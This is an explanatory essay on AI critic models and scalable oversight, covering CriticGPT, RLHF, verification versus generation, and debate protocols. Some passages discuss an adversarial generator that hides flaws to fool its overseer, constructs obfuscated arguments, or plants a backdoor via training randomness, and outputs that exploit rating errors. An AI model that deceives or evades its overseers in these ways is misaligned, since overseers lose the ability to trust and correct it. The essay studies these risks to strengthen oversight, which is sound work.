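# Do AI critic models help oversight more than they help capabilities?

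## Critics, overseers and reward signals: the two arguments

A critic model is an AI system that takes a task and an answer to it and describes what is wrong with the answer. Developers build critics because AI systems now produce code and other work faster than people can check it, and because some of that work is too difficult for people to check well. Critics appeal to AI safety researchers because a good critic can help people catch errors they would otherwise miss. But developers can also use a critic to train the system whose errors it finds, which improves that system's capabilities, meaning how well it performs tasks. These two uses have led to two opposing arguments, one that critics help human oversight of AI more than they help capabilities, and the other that they help capabilities just as much.

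*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses any file outside a directory named "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution worked out the file's full path and checked whether it started with "/safedir", which looks right. CriticGPT, a model the researchers had trained to write critiques, wrote that this check is insecure, partly because a user could give another directory a similar name, and suggested a safer comparison. A human rater who had missed the problem can then confirm it in a minute by noticing that the path "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" also starts with "/safedir", so the function would open that file.

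Once the bug is confirmed, the rater can reject the code so that nobody runs it. OpenAI can also add the rater's low score to the data it uses to train its next model, which may then write secure path checks without a critic's help. This second consequence is hard to classify as either "safety" or "capabilities", since a model that writes secure path checks is both a better programmer and a less dangerous one.

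### The parts and how they fit together

In the example, ChatGPT is the generator, the model that produces the answer, program, proof or plan. CriticGPT is the critic. The rater is the overseer, the person or weaker model that must decide whether to accept the generator's output. A discriminator is a model that only scores an answer as good or bad, without saying why. A critic can serve as a discriminator if developers treat an answer as bad whenever the critic finds a serious flaw in it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) did roughly this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* to compare the two abilities. Using a discriminator as a critic is harder, because a score alone doesn't give the overseer a stated flaw to confirm.

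Overseers shape AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. The generator writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rate them. Developers then train a reward model, a discriminator that learns to predict these ratings. Finally, they adjust the generator over many small steps so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This score is called the reward signal. The reward model saves human labour because people rate only a sample of answers and the model predicts their ratings for the rest. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT this way too, using contractors' ratings of its critiques.

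RLHF also passes on the raters' blind spots. If raters approve the "/safedir" check, the reward model learns to score such code highly and the generator learns to write more of it. Scalable oversight, the field that tries to deal with this problem, covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that unaided people cannot judge well. Critics are among the simplest of these methods. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, described the problem using two lines. One is the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, which rises with AI progress, and the other is the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate, which does not. Leike expected RLHF to start failing where the lines cross.

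Code review is already under strain. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports on a Harvard paper in which Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that developers with AI tools produced 30% more code. The average time to review and merge a proposed change rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and there was no statistically significant increase in completed software. Many firms have responded by using AI to review code too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of those surveyed, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

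*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a reviewer at OpenAI. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code. The reviewer's task is the same as the critic's in the "/safedir" case, but it can also read the rest of the codebase and run the program.

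A critic can raise the quality of a generator's output even if nobody retrains anything. In best-of-N selection a developer draws N answers from the generator, has a critic or discriminator rate them, and keeps the answer with the highest rating. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the rule as

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

where x is the prompt, the y's are the N answers and r is the rating. With a larger N the chance of drawing a strong answer goes up. So does the chance of drawing a bad answer that happens to exploit a mistake in the rating, which means that a flawed r can make matters worse as N grows.

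### The argument for critics

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made much of the safety case in this talk and in the essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. In premises, the argument runs:

1. Checking is easier than making. It takes less ability or effort to judge an answer than to produce a good one.
2. A critic passes that advantage on to a weaker overseer, who no longer has to find the flaws and only has to confirm them.
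3. The overseer gains more from the critic than the generator does.

It follows that work on critics favours oversight over capabilities.

The opening premise is the verification-generation asymmetry, the idea that judging something is often easier than making it. People who could never build a smartphone, for example, can compare two of them well enough to buy the better one. Applied to critics, the phrase covers two comparisons. The first is between writing a correct program and finding the bug in a faulty one, and it bears on whether a critic can keep up with a generator of similar ability. The second is between finding a bug and confirming one that somebody else has found. Leike relied on the second comparison when he described a language model that writes an entire codebase. A person who is told which line fails, and on which input, can check that claim far more easily than they can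 find the bug alone. The argument needs both comparisons to hold, because a critic helps oversight only if it can find flaws and the overseer can follow its findings.

Even where confirming is easier than finding, it takes time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a review comment as

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

where p is the chance that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of having a person check it, and F is the damage that a false alarm does. Suppose that a comment has a 40% chance of being correct, that a correct one saves an hour of later repair, that checking takes 15 minutes and that a false alarm wastes another 10. The expected value is 24 − 15 − 6, or three minutes saved. If the check took 20 minutes, the comment would cost more than it was worth. Some checks take far longer. In a talk on the same system, Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach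 to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled several comments on her own code that she first took to be wrong, and only after an hour's work did she find that the reviewer had been right.

An overseer who confirms a bug has good reason to reject the program. But if the critic makes no comments, or the overseer has dealt with all of them, the overseer knows only that this critic found nothing more, and it may have missed something. Accepting a program therefore requires more trust in the critic than rejecting one does. Trębacz reports that some developers have nonetheless begun to treat a clean review as a sign that code is safe to deploy.

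The argument's weakest premise is the one about relative gains. Easy checking and a helpful critic would establish that oversight improves, but not how much the generator improves from the same critic. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike claims that, if evaluation is easier, "assisted humans have an advantage over similarly smart AI generators". That compares an overseer and a generator at one moment, and it could be true of every generation of models even if the generator gained as much as the overseer from each new critic, or more. The essay then proposes using the improved evaluations as training signals for AI systems on harder and harder tasks, which is where the counterargument starts.

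### The counterargument

1. A critic that can tell good answers from bad is a reward signal.
2. Developers will use it as one.
3. The generator then improves as much as oversight did.

If all three hold, building critics does not favour oversight, whatever its builders intend.

The main idea comes from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei about AI progress in general, which does not discuss safety critics. Wei equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to create a reinforcement-learning environment, where a model tries things and receives a score. He concludes that the more easily answers to a task can be checked, the more easily developers can train AI to do it, and he calls this "verifier's law". Leike considers the asymmetry between solving a task and checking the answer good news for supervision, while Wei
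 expects it to lead AI to master every solvable task that is easy to check.

However, a critic can fall short on several of Wei's own conditions for a good reward signal and still help an overseer. Wei argues that training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely matches quality, and the score ranks answers by how good they are. An overseer can dismiss a critic's false alarms, as contractors who worked with CriticGPT often did, but a training run without a person in it uses the score even when it is wrong.

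Still, an imperfect critic can be enough. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) describes a critic that predicts whether a proposed idea will improve a machine-learning program. The researchers ran the critic several times on each idea and took a majority vote, settling on 16 runs as a fair balance between reliability and compute. An idea earned a reward of +1 if the majority predicted an improvement and −1 otherwise. The researchers ran no experiments during this training to check the critic's predictions. The model that proposed the ideas still generally improved with more training on the two tasks they report, designing clustering algorithms and generating graphs, though the trend was clearer on graphs. The reward used only the critic's verdict, so nothing had to be intelligible to a person.

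The words of a critique can help a generator too, because they can include what to change and how, which a score does not. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a critic trained from the outset to help a generator with writing tasks that have no rule-based test of correctness. The critic is rewarded when its critique picks out a real weakness, the generator acts on it, and the revised answer improves in the intended respect.

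Some of the best-known safety critics were always intended to help train models. McAleese and colleagues distinguish scalable oversight, which aims to improve a human judge, from work on self-correction, which aims to improve the underlying model's capability. Yet they say the ultimate goal of scalable oversight is to help people evaluate output "in order to train better and safer policies", where a policy is the model being trained. They did not run that last step because it was too expensive, and assumed that raters who catch more bugs would produce data that trains a better model. Saunders and colleagues also hoped to use critiques for a better training signal. This goal is consistent with a concern for safety, because researchers who worry that bad ratings will train bad behaviour want critics to improve those ratings.

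The same critic will not necessarily do both jobs. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI wants training-time checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise false alarms, and can give those checks extra information about the task. The reviewer that engineers see must comment sparingly and handle code whose purpose nobody has fully written down. They warn that a single verifier for both settings "risks failure in both". This weakens the claim that every critic good enough for an overseer is ready to serve as a reward signal. It weakens the broader worry less, because the Codex generator and the Codex reviewer are the same underlying model doing different tasks, and the researchers expect its raw intelligence in both roles to increase together.

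The remaining claim is that the generator improves *as much* as oversight does. A usable reward signal implies that the generator improves somewhat, but doesn't show how much. Like the argument it answers, the counterargument doesn't establish the relative size of the two gains. Checking may well be easier than making, even as critics help weak overseers and developers train on the critics' verdicts. The two sides disagree only about relative size, and they can't settle that without saying what they are measuring.

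### Three senses of "differentially"

Writers on AI safety often say that research should help safety "differentially". *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* uses the word when discussing a related objection, that automating research on alignment (making AI systems do what people want) is so close to automating AI research in general that it will be hard to speed up one more than the other. The word can mean at least three things.

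"More" can mean a *larger gain* on some common measure, where oversight and capabilities both improve but oversight improves more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes something like this. It recommends that AI companies track safety progress relative to capabilities progress, for instance by surveying staff about how much AI has raised their productivity, to see whether safety teams benefit as much as the others. A common measure is hard to find, however. The share of bugs a reviewer catches and the share of programs a generator gets right are both percentages, but there is no obvious way to compare a ten-point gain on one with a ten-point gain on the other.

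Helping oversight can also mean *narrowing the gap* between the overseer and the system. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research and development needs and how much it gets. Trębacz makes the same comparison when she asks that people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. She calls the region where it doesn't the "oh no zone". The gap also depends on things other than the critic's quality. It widens if the generator produces more code or if each decision carries higher stakes. Having a good critic doesn't close the gap by itself, since a company may skip the review to save time or money.

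Finally, it can mean a *better outcome than without the critic*. Chan and colleagues point out that the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, so a critic might do good by coming before the systems that most need checking, or do harm by making those systems arrive sooner. Nobody can observe what would have happened if developers had not built the critic, so it has to be estimated.

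Suppose the generator and overseer are measured on a single scale, at levels G and O without the critic and G′ and O′ with it. The overseer's gain, O′ − O, is larger than the generator's gain, G′ − G, exactly when the gap between them shrinks from G − O to a smaller G′ − O′. But people often report gains as percentages, and then this equivalence no longer holds.

Suppose a generator can reliably write programs of up to 400 lines and an overseer can reliably judge programs of up to 100 lines. A company builds a critic, gives it to the overseer and also trains the generator on the critic's verdicts. Afterwards, the overseer can judge programs of up to 200 lines and the generator can write programs of up to 600. These figures are invented. The last two rows of the table show two guesses at what the company would have done without a critic.

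| Situation | Generator can write | Overseer can judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic | 400 lines | 100 lines | 300 lines |
| With the critic | 600 lines | 200 lines | 400 lines |
| No critic, but the company trains on automated tests instead | 600 lines | 100 lines | 500 lines |
| No critic, and the company finds no other reward signal | 400 lines | 100 lines | 300 lines |

The overseer's reach has doubled while the generator's has grown by half, so the critic has helped oversight more in percentage terms. But the gap between them has widened from 300 lines to 400 because the generator gained more lines than the overseer did. A claim that critics help oversight more than capabilities is therefore incomplete unless it states both the measure and the alternative that critics are compared with.

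What would have happened without the critic matters as much as the choice of measure. If automated tests would have taken the generator to 600 lines anyway, the gap without the critic would have been 500 lines, so building the critic narrowed it. If the generator would have stayed at 400 lines, the gap would have been smaller without the critic. An experiment on the critic would give the same results in both cases.

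## When checking is easier than making

The safety case for critics assumes that checking an answer takes less ability or effort than producing one. Defenders of this assumption often cite P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science, and everyday experience of judging papers, products and employees. The conjecture implies much less than they sometimes conclude from it. Everyday experience is better evidence, but the exceptions include some of the work an overseer would most want a critic to check.

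### What P ≠ NP would establish

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning its worst-case running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One NP problem is whether a van can make a round trip of 20 towns within 1,000 kilometres. Anyone with such a route can prove the answer is yes by adding up the distances. Finding the route may be much harder, since 20 towns allow about 60 quadrillion round trips.

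Every problem in P is also in NP, because anyone who can solve a problem quickly can check a claimed answer by solving the problem again. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If so, some algorithm must be able to break state-of-the-art encryption and automate the proofs of theorems (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP.

A proof of P ≠ NP would establish that some problems have quick checks but no method that solves every case quickly. It would not show how often the hard cases come up in practice, or how wide the gap between checking and solving is. The gap can shrink while the conjecture stays open. One central problem in NP, 3-SAT, asks whether n on-off switches can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three switches. Aaronson (2026) reports that in October an OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time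 grows roughly as

$$\exp\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)$$

This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that no algorithm could be that fast. But the new running time still outgrows every polynomial, so it doesn't show that 3-SAT is in P.

A proof that P ≠ NP also wouldn't show that checking is easy. A problem belongs to NP only if its "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly, so the conjecture only covers problems where checking is already easy. Nobody has shown that judging a codebase or a research plan is easy in this sense.

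As of December 2026, P versus NP is still open, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof, found by its model Claude, of a related result, VP ≠ VNP, which is the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations built from additions and multiplications. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the paper's statement that it resolves this problem and not P versus NP. Before that autumn's results, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argued in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that nobody had a viable approach to P versus NP. A proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including strange ones that never search for a solution.

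Fortnow also distinguishes the formal conjecture that P ≠ NP from the everyday idea that people can efficiently compute whatever they can efficiently check. In the everyday sense, Fortnow thinks AI is already delivering most of the benefits people would expect from P = NP, while encryption stays secure. This weakens any case for critics that rests on the conjecture, because P ≠ NP could be true and AI could still make good answers so easy to produce that checking them becomes the harder part of the job.

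### Leike's evidence

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike argues, mostly from practical examples, that evaluation is easier than generation in five areas: formal problems, sports and games, consumer products, jobs, and academic research. For formal problems, he cites P ≠ NP and adds that the gap also appears in practice, in the algorithms people have found for tasks such as graph problems and proof search. For games, he points out that spectators can tell who is ahead in a chess or football match even if they could never play at that level. For jobs, he argues that it would be uneconomical for a company to spend as much effort judging an employee's work as the employee spends doing it. If evaluation didn't work with much less effort, promotions and firings would be close to random, and companies that skipped them would do better.

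Leike's most specific figures are for academic research. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, from four reviews of three hours each. When NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had separate committees judge the same papers, they still agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject. They agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk or spotlight. By comparison, he puts agreement between the people who labelled model outputs for OpenAI at 70–80%.

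The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because committees that reject most papers will agree on many rejections by chance. If each committee accepts a quarter of submissions, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At 77% agreement, the papers that one committee accepts and the other rejects make up 11.5% of all submissions, or 46% of the papers the first committee accepts. Reviewers evidently learn something about a paper's quality with about a hundredth of the authors' effort, but one acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good. Two committees can also agree because they both missed the same error. Leike limits the conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

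The list also has a selection effect. Leike says that any sport *worth watching* is easy to judge, and people presumably stop watching the others. Consumer products aren't filtered this way. Buyers need laboratory equipment to tell whether a nutritional supplement works or contains contaminants, and Leike notes that such markets often fill up with poor products.

He gives several other exceptions. Signing your own name is easier than deciding whether a signature is genuine. It is easy to encrypt or hash a picture of a dog (hashing turns it into a short, scrambled code), but very difficult to tell whether a given string of data came from a picture of a dog. Leike also warns that inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, he says someone who controls only the random numbers in a training run can plant a backdoor in the resulting model, and a reviewer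 who doesn't know about this trick will find nothing wrong with the training code.

Leike's last exception applies to code review. Code is easy to check largely because the overseer can run it. An overseer who fears that a program will attack the computer it runs on has to review it before running it, and Leike grants that rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program will ever behave in some specified way. An overseer of a powerful and untrusted generator could have to check code that is both designed to deceive and unsafe to run.

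### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short post with a single counterexample. Writing a program that halts (eventually stops) is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Wentworth concludes that P ≠ NP gives people the wrong intuition, because it shows at most that checking is easier among problems chosen for being easy to check.

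Several commenters replied that the example changes the task halfway through. Wentworth's generator has to produce one program of its own choosing, while the verifier has to be able to check any program. Another commenter's example shows the same shift more clearly. Anyone can produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but someone who receives only the product may have to factor it to check, which is very hard for large numbers. If the person who made the number also hands over the two primes, the check is easy. The difficulty of checking therefore depends on what the generator has to supply along with its answer.

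Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, based his reply on this freedom to ask for more. Suppose someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that measures 6.000001 inches. The buyer can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Likewise, an overseer who asks for a program that halts, and gets one whose halting depends on a deep question in mathematics, can tell the generator to try again. The overseer only has to find one acceptable program among those the generator offers, not judge every possible program.

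Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary. A generator that is trying to fool the overseer will produce work that only seems clear, so the overseer won't know to send it back. In Wentworth's view, the everyday examples work only because nobody expects the checker to catch everything. If missing an error in a paper carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review one. He added that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

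Christiano replied that under the same penalty nobody would be competent to write papers either. He argued that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI. He accepted that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, which he attributed to an attacker being able to hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to look everywhere. But an AI can do that searching, and although it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, in Christiano's experience it is quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. He challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

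The two could not agree on this point. Wentworth said that if such vulnerabilities existed, people would mostly fail to recognise them, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that there are none. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure C code, and cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people can't always follow a lawyer who correctly points out a flaw. Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, or ten, or a hundred. They can also work in areas where the truth eventually comes out, such as security, where someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking into the system. He had looked at some results of the Underhanded C contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that misbehave, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly easily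 once they were explained. He then left the discussion and offered Wentworth the last word.

Christiano has the stronger argument about confirming flaws in software, largely because a working attack can settle a dispute that reasoning can't. Confirming a flaw can still take considerable effort. The OpenAI engineer needed an hour to see that a reviewer's comment on her own code was right, which is a mild example of what Christiano was asking for. His evidence is weaker for research plans and other work that has no equivalent of a working attack.

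Another commenter considered a loop in which an AI points out a flaw, people fix it, and the AI looks again. The commenter doubted that this would ever give people grounds to trust that no problems remain, which they need before they use the program.

### "Here is a flaw" and "there is no flaw"

Let f be a program, and let S(x, f(x)) mean that the program behaves acceptably on input x. The two claims that a reviewer might make are then

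$$\text{there is a flaw:}\quad \exists x\ \neg S(x, f(x))$$

$$\text{there is no flaw:}\quad \forall x\ S(x, f(x))$$

One bad input proves that a program has a flaw, but a proof that it has none must cover every input and is usually much longer. In complexity theory, if the program and the test S both run quickly and the inputs have limited length, the question "does this program have a flaw?" is in NP, with the bad input as its certificate. "Is this program free of flaws?" is in co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. Most researchers believe that NP and co-NP differ, which would mean that some flawless programs have no short proof that they are flawless, in any proof system. That conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP and also open.

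Checking the length of a route can be far easier than proving that no shorter one exists. In March 2003, according to Eurasia Review, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the data could confirm the length by addition. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better one could save at most 69 units, or less than a hundredth of one percent. Proving that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer. For most of that time, though, the researchers knew the largest improvement they might be missing, whereas a critic that stops finding faults provides no such limit.

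The same difference shows up in the "/safedir" function, which was supposed to refuse any file outside one directory. A single path, "/safedir_old/passwords.txt", shows that the original check is faulty. Suppose the programmer repairs it by requiring the full path to start with "/safedir/", including the final slash, so that the function now refuses that file. Before approving the repair, the overseer needs to know that no other path outside the directory gets through, and can't try them all. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ file names made of 20 lower-case letters, and a computer testing a billion per second would need more than 600 billion years to try them.

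So the overseer has to think about kinds of path, and may overlook one. A symbolic link is a file that redirects anyone who opens it to another file. If the function doesn't follow links when it works out the full path, "/safedir/notes" can pass the check and lead to a password file somewhere else. If a critic points this out and the programmer makes the function follow links before it checks, an attacker who can write to the directory might still swap an ordinary file for a link between the check and the opening of the file. Even a complete list of paths would miss this attack, because it depends on timing. An experienced programmer can confirm each of these flaws in minutes with a test, but after each repair, the overseer's only evidence that no flaws remain is that the critic reports no more.

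In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Luu quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Luu objects to people who conclude from this that informal reasoning matters more than testing. The links in "/safedir" support Luu's objection, because someone reasoning about the code can forget about links as easily as someone testing it.

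How much a critic's silence is worth depends on how often it catches the flaws that are there. Suppose 20% of programs have a serious flaw, and a critic catches 80% of these and never raises a false alarm. When the critic finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8} \approx 4.8\%$$

If the generator hides its flaws so well that the critic catches only 10% of them, the chance of a flaw after a clean review is about 18%, barely lower than before the review. Both reviews look the same to the overseer. A flaw the critic finds is equally easy to confirm in both cases.

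An overseer can get around some of this by asking for a different program. If users need only three files, the function can accept the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and open the matching file in a directory that users can't change. The overseer can then prove in a few lines that it never opens anything else, because there are only three cases. This is Christiano's policy of sending unclear work back. The drawback is that the new function can't open a file that somebody adds later. One commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* observed that most websites similarly give users a simple formatting language instead of letting them enter plain HTML, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless.

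The claim that an argument has no flaw is easiest to check in formal mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. But the paper came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so the computer could rule out a gap in the reasoning before any person understood it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

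Nobody has written such a statement for most software, and it would be impossible to write one for most plans. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on rewards for coding agents, attributes the difficulty to the fact that people never fully specify their intent, so any verifier checks only a stand-in for what they want. A critic that finds no flaw may have checked for the wrong thing. When a complete check exists, it also makes an excellent training target, as Wei argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*.

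### Debate and its limit

If a critic always found a flaw when there was one, its failing to find one would prove that there was none. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes approximating such a critic by training two AI systems to win debates against each other. The systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge then picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

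Critiques can be wrong, so the generator gets to answer them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. The generator writes a large change to a program, and the critic says that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The generator defends the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library, saying that the library behaves differently. The generator cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation is for another version. The judge can then settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without reading the rest of the change.

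To see how far this might go, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power. In this setup, longer debates let the judge settle harder questions.

| What the judge receives | When the answer is "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question q alone | H(q) | P |
| The question and an answer x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
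| The question, an answer x and a critique y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose number of turns grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The row with one critique describes a generator and a critic. Its formula is true if there is an answer x that survives every possible critique y. The judge only has to check one critique, because a perfect critic would find one that works if any existed. This row's class, Σ₂P, contains NP and co-NP, and researchers believe that it is larger than both. Long debates reach PSPACE, the class of all problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

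Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. No judge could count them. But Alice also has to state how many lie in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and they continue. After about 100 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge can test that, and otherwise only has to add and subtract.

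Irving and colleagues stress that these results are only analogies for real people and AI systems. The prime-counting debate also depends on Bob knowing which half is wrong. Bob can count the primes because he has unlimited computing power, but a real critic may know that the total is wrong without knowing where the error is.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions with people as the debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they call an obfuscated argument. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to be composite, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and so has no prime factors at all. The honest debater knows that one of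 these statements must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could factor the number by repeating the question for different values of X.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of that form. Their physics cases worried them more because the honest arguments were also long and depended on every step being right. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one side says is probably sound and the other says has an error somewhere. Checking steps at random helps only if there are many errors. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten has a 1% chance of finding it. With 100 false steps, the chance of finding at least one would be about 65%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors,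 and they believe that many important decisions have no such argument.

The problem also applies to critics. A critic could correctly give a program a low score without being able to show the overseer a flaw. As Christiano points out, a correct claim of a flaw is easy to confirm, but that doesn't help when the critic can't say what the flaw is.

One remedy is to make the generator record every step of its work in a form that people can judge. In the protocol that *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes, an opponent then points to a single step, and the judge checks only that one. The honest side needs little more computing power than the task takes, however much the dishonest side uses. But a full record that people can follow may be far too long to produce. If the generator leaves out detail and fills it in only where its opponent asks, obfuscated arguments become possible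 again.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to keep the shorter debates by changing who has to find the error. Alice breaks her answer into smaller claims, and Bob gives a probability that each is true. Alice must then pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins and the judge rejects the answer. For code, Alice therefore has to supply enough tests that her program is convincing even if Bob doubts any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice while using a similar amount of computation.

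An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much affect whether the conclusion holds. Otherwise the judge may reject a correct answer. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors found and corrected the error.

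## Generating, judging and explaining as separate abilities

Writing a good answer, judging an answer and explaining what is wrong with it are separate abilities. How often a critic detects a flaw it can't explain depends on how good it is at the last two. Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to measure all three on one scale in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

### Critiques of summaries

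The researchers chose topic-based summarisation, in which a model reads a passage and summarises one aspect of it. One passage describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and the reader learns only in the last words that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary of the story's setting mentioned a medieval kingdom but not the game. A helpful critique pointed out the omission, and a revised summary included the game.

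Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on human examples to write summaries, say whether a summary had flaws, write critiques, judge whether a critique was helpful, and revise summaries. The generator, discriminator and critic were therefore the same model given different tasks. If the critic failed to explain a mistake that the discriminator had detected, the reason couldn't be that the critic was a weaker model.

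In the main experiment, raters listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight of the model's critiques. The assisted raters found about 50% more flaws. When the model had written the summary, the share of summaries in which raters found anything wrong was 54% without critiques and 78% with them, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

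Raters who see many critiques might accept bad ones. To check this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Raters found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. The people who wrote the summaries considered 73% of the unassisted raters' critiques valid and 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, so assistance produced more critiques of about the same quality. However, most of the additional flaws were minor, and the task takes people at most about ten minutes, so these raters could have found many of the flaws by reading more carefully.

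The researchers also compared five models of different ability. The share of summaries in which raters found no flaws rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the best. The flaws in the better summaries were also harder to critique. Even so, the more capable models wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than the weaker models did. This supports the hope that a critic can keep up with a generator of the same ability. The pattern was less consistent on simpler artificial tasks, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it fundamental. They didn't know whether it would last if developers trained both the generator and the critic with reinforcement learning, as is now common.

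### G, D and C

To compare the three abilities, the researchers asked how good the generator's answers become when somebody uses each ability to choose among them.

- **G** is the average quality of a single answer from the generator.
- **D** is the average quality after best-of-N selection by the discriminator. The researchers keep the answer that the discriminator considers least likely to have a flaw.
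- **C** is the average quality after best-of-N selection by critique severity. The critic writes a critique of each answer, a person decides whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the least serious valid critique.

The main results use N = 2. On the artificial tasks, a program that knows the right answers takes the person's place.

D − G measures how much the model can improve its output by using its own judgement, and C − G measures how much a person can improve that output by checking critiques. The discriminator-critique gap, D − C, measures the part of the model's ability to judge that its critiques don't convey to a person.

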